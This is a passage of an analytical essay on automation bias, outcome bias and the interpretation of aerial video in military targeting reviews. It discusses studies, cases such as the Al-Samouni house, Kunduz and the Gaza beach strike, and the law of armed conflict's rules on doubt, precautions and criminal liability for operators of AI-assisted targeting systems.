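Approving a target in 20 seconds can be reasonable, for example when the approver is the last of several reviewers and analysts have already spent days on the evidence. The MITRE analysts' mistakes, made without time pressure, suggest that a slow approval can also be wrong. Review time matters most when it is too short for the checks the rules require. For example, someone who approves a target in 20 seconds cannot have opened the source images if doing so takes two minutes.

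Another useful record is the override rate, the share of the software's proposals that reviewers reject. A very low rate could mean that reviewers approve proposals whether or not they are correct, or that nearly all of the proposals are correct.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical review time | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Proposals rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 45 | 3 |
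| Wrong proposals approved | 5 | 47 |

The two units have the same review time and the same 5% override rate, but Unit A catches nearly all of the errors, while Unit B does about as well as someone rejecting proposals at random. The difference shows only in the error rates, which can't be calculated until someone finds out which proposals were wrong.

An army can't rely on complaints after strikes to find this out, because many mistakes are never discovered. It could instead have a separate team investigate random samples of approved and rejected proposals without seeing the software's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the Israeli army checked the system's output in a similar way, but not the decisions of the people reviewing that output.

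A high rate of wrong approvals would not by itself prove automation bias, because a unit might approve just as many mistakes when human analysts propose the targets. Its problem would then be poor review in general. To distinguish the two, the army would need to compare how often the unit approves wrong targets from software and from human analysts, using cases of similar difficulty. *Black Box Warfare* found Israeli personnel more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence, so the comparison might not show automation bias.

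No military appears to have published records of which images and documents reviewers opened when checking targets from Gospel, Lavender or Maven, or the rates at which reviewers catch these systems' errors. Records of what reviewers opened would help to explain why they miss errors. A reviewer who never opened an image that contradicted the software failed to check, while one who studied the image and approved the target anyway may have trusted the software too much or misread the image.

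## Experiments and cases on fact-finding after a strike

An investigator who reviews a drone strike watches much the same video as the crew did, often alongside the crew's own account. The main difference is that the investigator knows who died. A review usually has to establish both whether the people on the screen were fighters and what the attackers could reasonably have believed about them before firing. Knowing the outcome helps answer the first question but can distort the investigator's judgment on the second.

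Nasu (2025) describes a related divide in the law of armed conflict. Forces apply its rules during combat through training, supervision and feasible precautions, while outside reviewers use the same rules afterwards to evaluate what the forces did, and can reason differently.

### Judging a commander by the result

Under the law, investigators should consider only the information that was available when a commander decided. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can do this by asking laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience to judge military decisions in three hypothetical scenarios (Furze, 2019, *How do you judge tough military decisions?*). Everyone read the same facts about each decision, but some participants learned that no civilians had died and others that civilians had.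 The outcome influenced most participants to some degree, and they tended to call the attack lawful if no civilians had died and unlawful if civilians had.

This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by a result the decision-maker could not have known. All four groups in Furze's account showed it. Israeli students with combat experience showed it least, and Australian military officers also showed less of it than the other students. Broude and Levy cautiously conclude that people with operational experience may be less prone to outcome bias than legal experts.

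Something other than experience may have protected the veterans, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to fight in a war. Furze also gives the order of the groups but not the size of the differences. A small outcome bias does not show that someone judges well. Suppose veterans called an attack lawful 95% of the time when no civilians died and 90% when civilians died, while lawyers did so 70% and 45% of the time. The veterans would be less biased by the outcome, but they might simply approve of nearly everything. If the attack was unlawful on the information available, they would be wrong more often than the lawyers. Levy warns against concluding that experienced officers should do the judging, since they can be overconfident.

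The outcome of a strike is sometimes legitimate evidence of what the crew could have known. Suppose an investigator has an incomplete record and thinks there is a 20% chance that children were visible on the crew's screen. If children die in 60% of strikes where they were visible beforehand and in 10% of the others, learning that a child died should raise the estimate to 60%. But if the investigator already has everything the crew saw and heard, the death is no further evidence of what they could have known. Broude and Levy's participants were in the second position because the scenario gave them the facts.

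In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń report ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People who learned that an action had caused harm thought the harm had been more probable than did people who learned of a neutral outcome, so they judged the person responsible more negligent. An investigator who sincerely tries to ignore the deaths from a strike may still overestimate how foreseeable they were.

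Even without this bias, reviewers may disagree. *Unreliable protection* tested judgements of proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Experts and military officers understood the principle in the abstract, but neither group reached reasonable agreement when applying it.

### Police video and the stories that come with it

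Most experiments on how people interpret recorded violence use police or crime video, usually filmed at close range and often in colour, so they are an imperfect guide to reviews of drone strikes. They do share an important feature with those reviews, because the viewer receives the footage together with somebody's account of it.

In *Believing is Seeing*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) used six minutes of real body-camera video in which a police officer beats a drunk, uncooperative but non-violent man with a baton. In his written report, the officer claimed the man had hit him first. The researchers added a false statement that the man had a knife in his pocket. In a separate check, all 43 viewers said the video showed no knife.

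In the first of two experiments, 408 Americans read the report, watched the video, or did both in either order. Those who did both still drew conclusions that fitted the false report. They viewed the man more negatively and the officer more positively, and were more likely to think the force was justified. How strongly they identified with the police also predicted how much they recalled that matched the report.

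The knife is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a camera might not show a knife in someone's pocket and it was not absurd to believe the officer about it. The claim that the man struck first is a better test, because the camera was running at the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people remember a detail without remembering where it came from, so they can later believe they saw something they only read. An investigator who reads the crew's report before watching its video could make the same mistake.

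Viewers also learn the outcome from headlines. Roche, Fenimore and Taylor (2022), in *But did they get it "right"?*, showed 943 young American adults the same short, poorly recorded video of police using deadly force against a Black civilian, and told each of them one of four outcomes, chosen at random. Respondents considered the officers' actions more appropriate if they were told that the civilian held a weapon. Some of this shift may be reasonable, because officers are more likely to have seen a weapon if there was one, but viewers make an error when they give the officers credit for a lucky guess.

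In Sommers, *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?*, mock jurors' prior opinions of the police also coloured how they interpreted real footage, and they ended up considerably polarised. People may not notice this bias in themselves. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2018), in *Objectivity is a Myth for You but Not for Me or Police*, describe a "bias blind spot" in which people expect bias in how others view a crime but not in how they view it themselves.

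### Camera angle and playback speed

Two recordings of the same act can make it seem more or less intentional. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared footage from body cameras with footage from dashboard cameras, which show the wearer from outside. In one of its eight experiments, 105 people watched one man bump into another and rated how intentional the bump was on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 2.66 for the body camera and 3.25 for the dashboard camera.

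The researchers think the difference arises because viewers attribute less intent to a person they can barely see. It disappeared when the body camera also captured the wearer's arms or feet during deliberate acts, such as tipping over a cup. Adding the wearer's photograph and name did not remove it.

People considered more than intent when making a legal decision. In the last experiment, 203 people in Chicago read a police report about an officer who startled a driver into crashing, and some also watched a video.

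| Evidence | Average rating of the officer's intent | Would indict for assault |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2.10 | 73% |
| Report and body camera | 3.09 | 49% |
| Report and dashboard camera | 3.63 | 71% |

People who only read the report saw the least intent, yet they were the most willing to indict. Turner and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that readers may have imagined something different from what the video showed. The camera angle strongly affected the decision to indict, but lower ratings of intent do not fully explain that effect.

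Drone video shows the people on the ground but not the crew that fires. If Turner's explanation applies, reviewers may see purpose in the movements of a man on a road while thinking of the strike as something that simply happened. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Reviewers can also slow a recording down, which helps them notice details but may change their sense of how long people had to think. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, by Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse, reports four experiments with 1,610 people, who watched either surveillance footage of a murder or video of violent contact in American football. Those who saw an action in slow motion judged it to be more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act.

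The researchers then simulated 1,000 juries of 12 people each. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), 39 juries would have begun deliberating unanimously ready to convict after watching at normal speed, compared with 150 after slow motion. That is a roughly fourfold increase, but if jurors decide independently, it corresponds to a rise from about 76% to 85% in the share of individuals favouring conviction. Telling viewers how much time had passed reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that some of it also remained when viewers saw both speeds.

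Later results are mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees who watched fouls in slow motion were more likely to choose a severe punishment. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found that speed made no significant difference to how much intent elite officials saw. Raffaella Ribatti, Tiziana Lanciano and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people a fatal-looking assault on a bus at five speeds, from 12% slower than normal to 12% faster. Speed had no overall effect on judgements of intent or accountability, though viewers of the slowest version held the attacker more accountable for killing the victim than viewers of the fastest version did. The speed changes were slight, so the experiment is weak evidence about footage that reviewers study frame by frame.

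Slow motion could make a strike review unfair to either side. It could make a man's turn towards a building look planned, or give the impression that a crew had ample time to notice a child who was visible for only a second.

### How the words "war crime" affect belief

Investigators also attach labels. *Law Wars* (Krebs, 2020) tested whether the legal label on an investigation report changes how far people believe the facts in it. In January 2017, a representative sample of 1,983 Jewish Israelis read the summary of an invented investigation, with a logo and serial number. In the summary, a Hamas fighter killed an Israeli soldier with a bomb in the West Bank. Three soldiers then chased him into a market, shooting repeatedly, and killed him and several unarmed Palestinian bystanders.

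All participants read this same account, except that half read that four bystanders had died and half read that 14 had. Krebs randomly varied the report's conclusion and its author, which was either the UN Secretary-General's office or Israel's Ministry of Defense. Participants then rated how believable the facts were, on a scale that Krebs converted to 0–100.

| Conclusion of the report | Average belief in the facts | Participants who thought the facts true |
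|---|---|---|
| Israel did not violate international law | 58.8 | 65% |
| No conclusion was possible | 47.2 | 49% |
| Israel violated international law | 42.3 | 44% |
| Israel committed war crimes | 37.2 | 36% |

The "war crimes" version also raised people's anger at the report by 22 points compared with the version that reached no conclusion. It did not increase their guilt or their empathy for the victims, both of which stayed low. The number of deaths did not affect belief.

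Who wrote the report mattered about as much as the choice between some of the labels. Reports from the ministry scored 10 to 12 points higher than identical ones from the UN, depending on the calculation. When the report reached no conclusion, average belief was 55.7 for the ministry's version and 38.5 for the UN's.

Right-wing and religious participants were more likely to reject reports that blamed Israel, and their anger already rose when a report mentioned a "violation". Left-wing and secular participants were also significantly angrier about "war crimes" than about a "violation", so the harsher term affected people on both sides of Israeli politics. Across all the reports, average belief was 50.7 among secular participants and 36.3 among orthodox participants.

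Krebs infers that investigators who want people to accept their facts should consider leaving legal conclusions to others, or at least avoiding the language of crime. She had already argued in *The Legalization of Truth in International Fact-Finding* (2016) that legal language triggers biases about contested events. The experiment supports the general point, but it did not include a report that gave the facts without any judgement. The "no conclusion" version told people that the evidence was limited and inconclusive, which is a good reason to doubt the facts. People might have been more willing to accept the facts from a report that only stated them.

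Rejecting the facts because of the label may also be more reasonable than it looks. A reader who is confident that the army obeys the law, and who sees a shooting that sounds accidental described as a war crime, has some reason to suspect the author of bias and trust the author's facts less. A reader who distrusts the army could reason the same way about a report that clears it. Both would be reasoning consistently from their existing beliefs, but they would end up disagreeing more. Because the event was invented, the experiment cannot show which participants were closer to the truth.

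Legal language may have other benefits. Wallace, in *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators?*, used surveys from several countries that had experienced conflict and found that people exposed to the laws of war were significantly less supportive of wartime abuses. Both this finding and Krebs's could be right, because Wallace measured attitudes to conduct in general, whereas Krebs measured belief in a particular accusation against the participants' own army.

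The killing of Razan Al-Najjar, a Palestinian paramedic shot during protests at the Gaza border in 2018, illustrates Krebs's concern. Israeli military investigators reportedly concluded soldiers had fired at other people close to her. The New York Times used interviews and hundreds of videos and photographs to establish that a bullet fired into a crowd containing medics had ricocheted and hit her. Both accounts suggest the sniper was not aiming at her directly, but they differ on whether anyone nearby was a threat. Israel's chief military lawyer had already ordered a criminal investigation when a UN commission found the shooting unlawful in February 2019. Israeli politicians rejected the commission's report as biased, and the public argument became mainly about blame.

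### Firewood at the Al-Samouni house

After the 2009 war in Gaza, investigators disagreed about why Israeli forces had attacked the house where 21 members of the Al-Samouni family died. A UN mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone investigated without Israel's cooperation and treated the strike as a deliberate attack on civilians.

Survivors had told the mission that five men stepped outside to collect firewood just before the first projectile landed beside them. More projectiles hit the house within minutes, after the surviving men went back in. The survivors also said that Israeli soldiers on nearby roofs could see the men clearly. With only this evidence, it was natural to conclude that the soldiers knew whom they were attacking.

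It later emerged that the commander had mistaken the firewood for rocket launchers on a drone image. In April 2011, Goldstone wrote in the Washington Post that the attack apparently resulted from this mistake. He also withdrew the broader conclusion that Israel had intentionally targeted civilians as a matter of policy. The other three members of the mission publicly stood by their report.

Goldstone had a good reason to reconsider, because the image suggested a motive for firing that the mission had not known about and that had nothing to do with killing civilians: the commander saw rocket launchers. But this explains the first shot better than the later ones. To judge the attack on the house, an investigator also needs to know what the commander believed about the people inside.

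No one could answer that question from the image. A UN committee that followed up the mission's findings noted in March 2011 that soldiers from the commander's unit had ordered some of the family into the house. It added that air force officers had reportedly told the commander that civilians might be there, although he denied receiving a warning. The Israeli military closed the case in 2012 without charges.

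An investigator could therefore err by starting from either the survivors' accounts or the commander's screen. Survivors knew that the men were carrying wood but could not know what the commander saw. An investigator who starts from the screen can understand the commander's mistake and then stop asking what else he had heard.

### The fuel tankers in Kunduz

In another case from 2009, German courts had to decide how much a commander could have learned from aerial video. That September, six years before the attack on the Kunduz hospital, Taliban fighters stole two NATO fuel tankers, which got stuck on a river bank in Kunduz province in northern Afghanistan. Local people gathered to take the fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the nearby German base, asked American aircraft to bomb the tankers. Furze puts the death toll at up to 142, most of them civilians.

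Klein watched infrared video from the aircraft, which showed people around the tankers but not who they were. An Afghan informant said by telephone that they were all insurgents. The aircrews offered to fly low over the crowd first to scatter it, but Klein declined.

The German federal prosecutor closed the criminal investigation in 2010 after concluding that the German officers had not known civilians were present. Relatives of the dead then sued the German state for compensation. The regional court in Bonn watched the aircraft's video and treated it as key evidence. It rejected the claim, concluding that Klein could not have recognised the people as civilians from those images. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the result in 2016, holding that Klein had not breached his duties and that the compensation law did not cover combat operations abroad.

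Watching the video was a sensible way to avoid outcome bias, since it let the judges see roughly what the commander had seen instead of reasoning backwards from the deaths. But when a video is too poor to reveal civilians, failing to see any doesn't show that none were there. If a court asks only whether civilians were recognisable, a worse camera makes a commander's mistake easier to excuse, so the court also has to ask what the commander could have done about the uncertainty. Klein had the informant's statement, which counts in his favour, but it was a label that could not be confirmed from the video. A low pass might have tested it, because villagers and fighters may react differently to an aircraft, and would have given everyone a chance to leave.

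Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In a submission to the court, Open Society Justice Initiative (2019), a legal organisation, argued that rules protecting civilians have limited practical effect unless somebody establishes the facts about their deaths. In 2021 the court found Germany's investigation adequate. Klein's criminal liability depended on what he had known, so the exact number and identity of the victims would not have changed that decision. But they would still matter to the families and to anyone trying to learn how often such an informant is wrong.

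### One video of a boat, two descriptions

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the US government said was carrying drugs. A second attack killed two men who had survived the first. Members of Congress watched aerial video of the attack that December. Jim Himes, a Democrat, described two people in clear distress with a wrecked boat and no means of moving it. Tom Cotton, a Republican, said he saw two survivors trying to turn over a boat full of drugs so that they could "stay in the fight".

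They agreed that there were two survivors and a badly damaged boat, but disagreed about what the men were trying to do. A man pulling at an overturned hull might be trying to save cargo or keep from drowning, and both could look much the same from above. The difference mattered because the laws of war protect shipwrecked people who are not taking part in hostilities.

The politicians' descriptions differed along party lines, as in the experiments on police video, but two statements cannot show that party loyalty caused the difference. Both politicians had also heard the military's explanation before speaking. To separate these influences, researchers would have to show the video to people who knew nothing about the boat and ask them to describe the men's movements before hearing anyone's account.

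### Watching again and going to look

Replaying the operator's video can reveal something that everyone missed, such as a child, but not something that the camera failed to record. Agreement among reviewers is reassuring about the facts only if they have different evidence. If an army showed the Al-Samouni image to ten other officers without telling them what it was, and eight saw rocket launchers, this would be good evidence that the commander's mistake was understandable. It would not make it more likely that the men had carried rocket launchers, because all ten officers would be responding to the same misleading shapes.

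The recording also reflects the operator's expectations. An operator who thinks a man is a fighter will keep the camera on him, zoom in on his hands and perhaps switch to infrared. A later reviewer then has hours of video of the suspect but none of the family next door. The crew's radio calls and written report may come with the recording, so the reviewer learns the crew's label for the man while watching him. Krebs argues that aerial images create "avatars" that replace the real people on the ground, and that there is no effective way to refute them. A review that uses only those images has the same problem.

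People who visit the site can find out what was under a roof, what a blurred object was, why someone was there and what happened before the drone arrived. In Kabul, reporters who spoke to Ahmadi's family and colleagues could explain a day of driving that analysts had watched without understanding. This evidence is independent of the video, so when it agrees with the video, it confirms the findings much more strongly than a second viewing would.

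Ground evidence has its own weaknesses. Witnesses may be afraid, have an interest in the result, or remember details they heard from someone else. Physical evidence can also disappear quickly. When German soldiers inspected the site of the Kunduz strike later the same day, the bodies were gone, which made it harder to establish how many people had died and who they were.

A witness on the ground also cannot say what a commander saw on a screen, so investigators need the original video, messages and logs. But interviews on the ground can reveal a fact that the commander could have obtained, and investigators can then trace why it did not reach him or why he disregarded it. At the Al-Samouni house, that fact was the previous day's order sending the family indoors.

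## What the law of armed conflict assumes about human judgement

A commander who kills civilians after mistaking them for fighters has not necessarily broken the law of armed conflict. Nobody can be certain about a target before firing, so the main targeting rules concern what attackers believed, what they expected and what they could have found out. These rules protect civilians only if attackers notice when their evidence is weak, but labels and automated cues can make weak evidence seem strong.

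The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never joined. Both accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice, but they don't always accept the treaty's wording.

| Rule in the Protocol | What the attacker has to judge | What a wrong label can do |
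|---|---|---|
| In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian (Article 50) | Whether there is doubt | Remove the doubt |
| In case of doubt, presume that a school or house has no military use (Article 52) | Whether there is doubt about how people use the building | Hide a change of use |
| Do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful (Article 57) | Which checks are practicable | Make further checks seem unnecessary |
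| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (Articles 51 and 57) | How many civilians the attack will harm and what it will achieve | Count civilians as fighters |

Reviewers have to judge an attack as a reasonable commander would have with the information available at the time, although outcome bias makes this difficult. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of that information. "Reasonable use" matters because a commander can have the right information and still interpret it badly.

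### How much doubt the law allows

The presumption of civilian status protects people only when the attacker has doubts about them. In a hypothetical case, a commander attacks only when analysts are at least 90% sure that a man is a fighter. The analysts say they are 95% sure about each of 100 men. If their confidence is justified, about five of the men are civilians. If they are right only 75% of the time, about 25 are civilians, even though the commander followed the 90% rule every time.

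States also disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. According to the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, Britain added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

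The United States used to reject the presumption. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the earlier text of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which held that the presumption would demand a certainty that "would not account for the realities of war". But it still forbade attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative ideas about someone's status.

In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Pentagon general counsel Caroline Krass describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. The Pentagon adopted this position in July 2023, reversing its earlier one. Some military lawyers opposed the change. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change, however well intended, could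 endanger both groups.

The new presumption is weaker than it may sound. Krebs points out that the Manual still allows people to attack a target "even if they have some doubt". The Manual also bars them from treating someone as a target merely because he is a military-aged male (MAM), without additional information. Under this rule, the label "MAM" alone would not have justified the Uruzgan strike. But the soldiers there also had intercepted radio calls and reports of rifles, which they would probably have called additional information.

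Suppose intelligence and video together make it 60% likely that a man digging beside a road is laying a bomb. Read literally, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat him as a civilian, because there is doubt. Most people would call a 40% chance of error substantial, so he would also be treated as a civilian under the British test. Under the American text, a commander might argue that the information "indicates" a military target. None of the three texts gives a percentage, and lawyers generally accept that the required certainty depends on the circumstances.

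### How aerial images affect the rules

Krebs describes three ways aerial images affect how militaries apply the law. The most obvious is that the images supply facts, such as the number of people near a target. A commander who misreads the video may apply the correct rule but be mistaken about the facts.

Drone images also change which precautions are feasible. Article 57 does not list required checks, and what is feasible depends on time, risk and equipment. Krebs cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who argues that militaries with better technology may have heavier duties of care. A unit with a drone overhead and an hour to spare should therefore look before attacking, even if a unit without a drone could lawfully have relied on an informant. The American Manual lists visual identification from surveillance aircraft as an example of a feasible precaution. But once watching the video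 counts as the precaution, a commander may feel that the duty is complete even if the video cannot show what the commander needs to know.

The third effect concerns the law's vague standards of proof. Lawyers often describe the required standard as a "reasonable belief" that the target is lawful. In a 2006 case on targeted killings, the Israeli Supreme Court judge Dorit Beinisch wrote that the information must be "well based, strong, and convincing". Video adds uncertainty about what the sensor missed and whether viewers interpreted the images correctly, even though it seems to help meet such standards and often makes viewers feel more certain. If the law does not specify how much certainty is enough, that feeling can determine whether a target is judged lawful.

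Schmitt and Michael Schauss have proposed formulas for handling uncertainty in targeting. Krebs objects that these assume a rational decision-maker weighing objective information, and wants to extend them to include bias. In the example of the 100 men, the commander would replace the analysts' 95% with the 75% that their record supports. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires a record of how often the analysts are right.

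### The photographs from the Gaza beach

In 2014, Israeli officers attacked four boys on a Gaza beach. Journalists at a nearby hotel had photographed the boys minutes earlier, and their pictures clearly showed children. When Israel's Attorney General's office rejected the families' appeal in 2019, it accepted that an observer on the ground could easily have seen that they were children. But it held that the law required it to judge the attack from the perspective of the person who had approved it, who had relied on aerial video.

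The government also asked a military expert with experience of similar attacks to watch the video. He concluded that it was very difficult to tell the figures were not adults. The Supreme Court considered confidential intelligence in the families' absence and rejected their petition in April 2022.

This reasoning is sound about what the approving officer believed. He had not seen the photographs, and it would be hindsight to blame him for not knowing what they showed. But Article 57 also concerns what he could feasibly have found out. The photographs prove that the boys' ages were obvious from another angle, so an investigator should ask whether the military could have obtained a similar view. That may have been impossible, since Israel probably had nobody on the beach who could look, and the officers thought that fighters were about to collect weapons. Krebs complains that the government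 never explained why its main precaution was a camera that could not distinguish adults from children.

The government used the same video to show that its forces had been careful and to excuse their mistake. The camera could not reveal the boys' ages. It could still have helped the team look for bystanders, but it did not do this reliably either. The attack injured four other children whom the team had not seen, and Krebs suggests that zooming in on the suspects may have kept these children out of the picture.

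### Experts who disagree about proportionality

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive. *Unreliable protection*, by Daniel Statman and colleagues, tested how legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries and laypeople apply the proportionality rule. It examined whether they agreed with one another, responded to relevant factors and resisted biases. Unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers responded well to relevant factors. But the paper concludes that neither the experts nor the officers reached reasonable agreement, which casts doubt on the protection of civilians even when both sides try to obey the rule.

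People can respond to the right factors and still disagree greatly. In an invented example, one officer would accept two civilian deaths to destroy an ammunition store and ten to kill a senior enemy commander. A second officer would accept 20 and 100 for the same targets. Both accept five times as many deaths for the more valuable target. But if an attack on the commander is likely to kill 15 civilians, the first officer will consider it unlawful and the second well within the law.

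This disagreement among experts makes review difficult, because a court will struggle to call a decision unreasonable if some experts would have made the same one. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. A military could make its own commanders more consistent by setting a maximum number of expected civilian deaths, but their agreement would not show that the number was right.

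Misidentification adds to the problem by changing both sides of the comparison. If analysts mistake a family of ten for fighters, the commander will expect ten fewer civilian deaths and a larger military advantage. Two commanders with identical moral views could reach opposite conclusions because their analysts labelled the same people differently.

### Is an honest but biased mistake lawful?

The Pentagon's review of the Kabul strike found confirmation bias but no violation of the law. Defenders of such a conclusion can argue that the "reasonable commander" is a person under pressure, and that almost everyone is prone to bias without noticing it. The American Manual requires a good-faith assessment of the available information, and biased people are usually sincere. A stricter rule could also be unfair, because reviewers who know that a strike went wrong may find signs of bias in any decision.

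The opposing argument is that a biased judgement is, by definition, unwarranted by the evidence, so it is hard to call it a reasonable use of information. Sincerely believing a judgement also does not replace checking it. After preliminary findings on the Minab school strike became public, Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said the strike was a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake" (Human Rights Watch, *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability*, 2026).

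Reviewers can resolve part of this disagreement by considering verification separately from belief. The analysts in Kabul sincerely believed that the white Corolla carried a bomb, but if the strike team could have checked its number plate during eight hours of surveillance, failing to do so may still have violated the duty to verify. Bias might explain why nobody thought of checking, but it does not affect whether the check was feasible.

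A harder case arises when a team makes every feasible check and then misinterprets the results. If the plate had led to an aid organisation, analysts who already suspected the driver might have decided that his job there was a cover. A reviewer would then have to decide whether a reasonable commander could have reached the same conclusion. The law gives little guidance on how much ordinary human bias a reasonable commander may have.

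Rona (2026) stresses in *The Iranian School Strike* that only some breaches of the law of armed conflict are war crimes. A state can therefore be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a war crime.

In a Just Security analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026), Orenstein argues that the Minab strike was not necessarily a war crime under the International Criminal Court's strict standard, but was much worse than an unremarkable mistake. American military law might offer a more realistic route to prosecution, because it can punish someone who culpably neglects a legal duty without proof that they meant to hit a school. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that the attack may still have been criminal if it resulted from recklessness.

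### Can an operator misled by software be guilty?

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, considers an armed drone whose software mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle. In one version, the operator authorises the attack. In another, the drone will fire unless the operator intervenes, and the operator does nothing. In both, the operator should have recognised the error but did not because they trusted the software too much.

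The operator would probably not be guilty under the Statute of the International Criminal Court. To convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, judges must find that the attacker knew they were civilians and intended to attack them. An operator who thinks the car is a military vehicle has neither that knowledge nor that intent. Under the Statute, the mistake only has to be honest, although judges may take a very unreasonable mistake as a sign that the operator is lying.

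A charge of causing excessive civilian harm would be similarly hard to prove. The prosecution would have to show that the operator personally judged the expected harm to be excessive, and someone who relied on the software is unlikely to have made that judgement. One proposal is to treat operators as having knowledge if they deliberately avoided information that would have cast doubt on the target. Coco notes that the court has never endorsed this reading, and that the operator might still lack the intent to attack civilians.

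The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a broader standard that included recklessness, which means accepting that a result might happen without being certain that it will. National laws can go further and punish negligence, the failure to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

| Standard | Operator who never doubted the software | Operator who suspected an error but approved the attack |
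|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Recklessness | Probably not guilty | Could be guilty |
| Negligence | Could be guilty | Could be guilty |

Under a recklessness standard, operators who trust the software completely are, awkwardly, safer from prosecution than those who have doubts. Under a negligence standard, an operator can be convicted because of automation bias if a reasonable operator would have been more careful.

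Jovchevski and colleagues associate negligence with weak automation bias, which means failing to look at accessible evidence against the software. Strong automation bias means seeing that evidence and following the software anyway. It amounts to recklessness only if the operator realised that the target might be civilian, even though it may seem more blameworthy than the weak form. An operator who saw a child's bicycle beside a targeted car, but did not realise that the target might be civilian, would not be reckless.

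It may also be difficult to convict the operator's superiors. Commanders can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but if the operator lacked the necessary intent, there may have been no crime to prevent. Some scholars consider the unlawful act itself enough to hold the commander responsible, but Coco describes this as a minority view without support in case law.

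Coco suggests that lawmakers consider making negligence enough for a conviction when a crime is committed with automated weapons, or even removing the need to prove any state of mind. Sentences could be lighter than for intentional crimes. Early studies suggested that people show less automation bias when they are accountable for their decisions, though researchers dispute this. But such a law could punish the wrong person. If a superior allows 20 seconds per target, an operator has little chance to take reasonable care, and prosecuting the operator would not hold the superior accountable.

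### Must states correct for biases they know about?

The Protocol does not mention cognitive bias, so any duty to correct for it has to come from the requirement to take feasible precautions. Suppose a military knows that a warning about a white Corolla will make analysts more likely to mistake a water container for a bomb. If the team has an hour, and a colleague who has not heard the warning could look at the video within ten minutes, that second look is a feasible check. The United States cannot easily claim to be unaware of the problem, because in its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm the Pentagon told its services and intelligence organisations to review the training of image analysts as one way to reduce cognitive bias.

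However, a government can adopt a precaution as policy without accepting that the law requires it. The Manual preserves commanders' freedom to act "at the speed of relevance", and no treaty specifies which remedies for bias a military must use. The Pentagon has since cut much of its work on civilian harm. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the cuts against senior officers' advice, though the military may restore part of the programme. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. A new defense secretary can abandon efforts to reduce bias if they are only policy, but if they are part of the duty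 to take feasible precautions, the Pentagon would need another way to fulfil that duty.

Time pressure raises a similar question, because a check may be infeasible only because a commander has demanded speed. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time from one that people create. A nuclear missile typically arrives within 30 minutes of its launch, and no policy can lengthen that. In Gaza, an anonymous Israeli source said that superiors judged intelligence staff by the number of targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the practices such sources describe violated the duty to take precautions. If the accounts are accurate, this is a strong argument, since an army should not be able to excuse a missing check by pointing to its own demand for more targets. The argument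 would be weaker for any target that was about to launch an attack.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if Lavender's reviewers had no reasonable chance to check its targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not to automation bias.

Amoroso and colleagues also argue that, because Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people who were not lawful targets. But the same is true of any large campaign. A military that is 99% sure of each of 1,000 targets should still expect to be wrong about ten of them. Since the law allows attacks despite some doubt, the certainty of some errors across a campaign cannot by itself make the campaign unlawful. It is more useful to ask whether feasible checks would have removed many of the errors.

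The checks that would help depend on where the errors come from. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of these systems into roughly three steps, which are legal qualification (what kinds of people the military may attack), classification (whether a particular person is one of them), and identification or location (whether the military has found that person). Checking only that a target is male addresses at most the last step.

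### Automation bias in international texts

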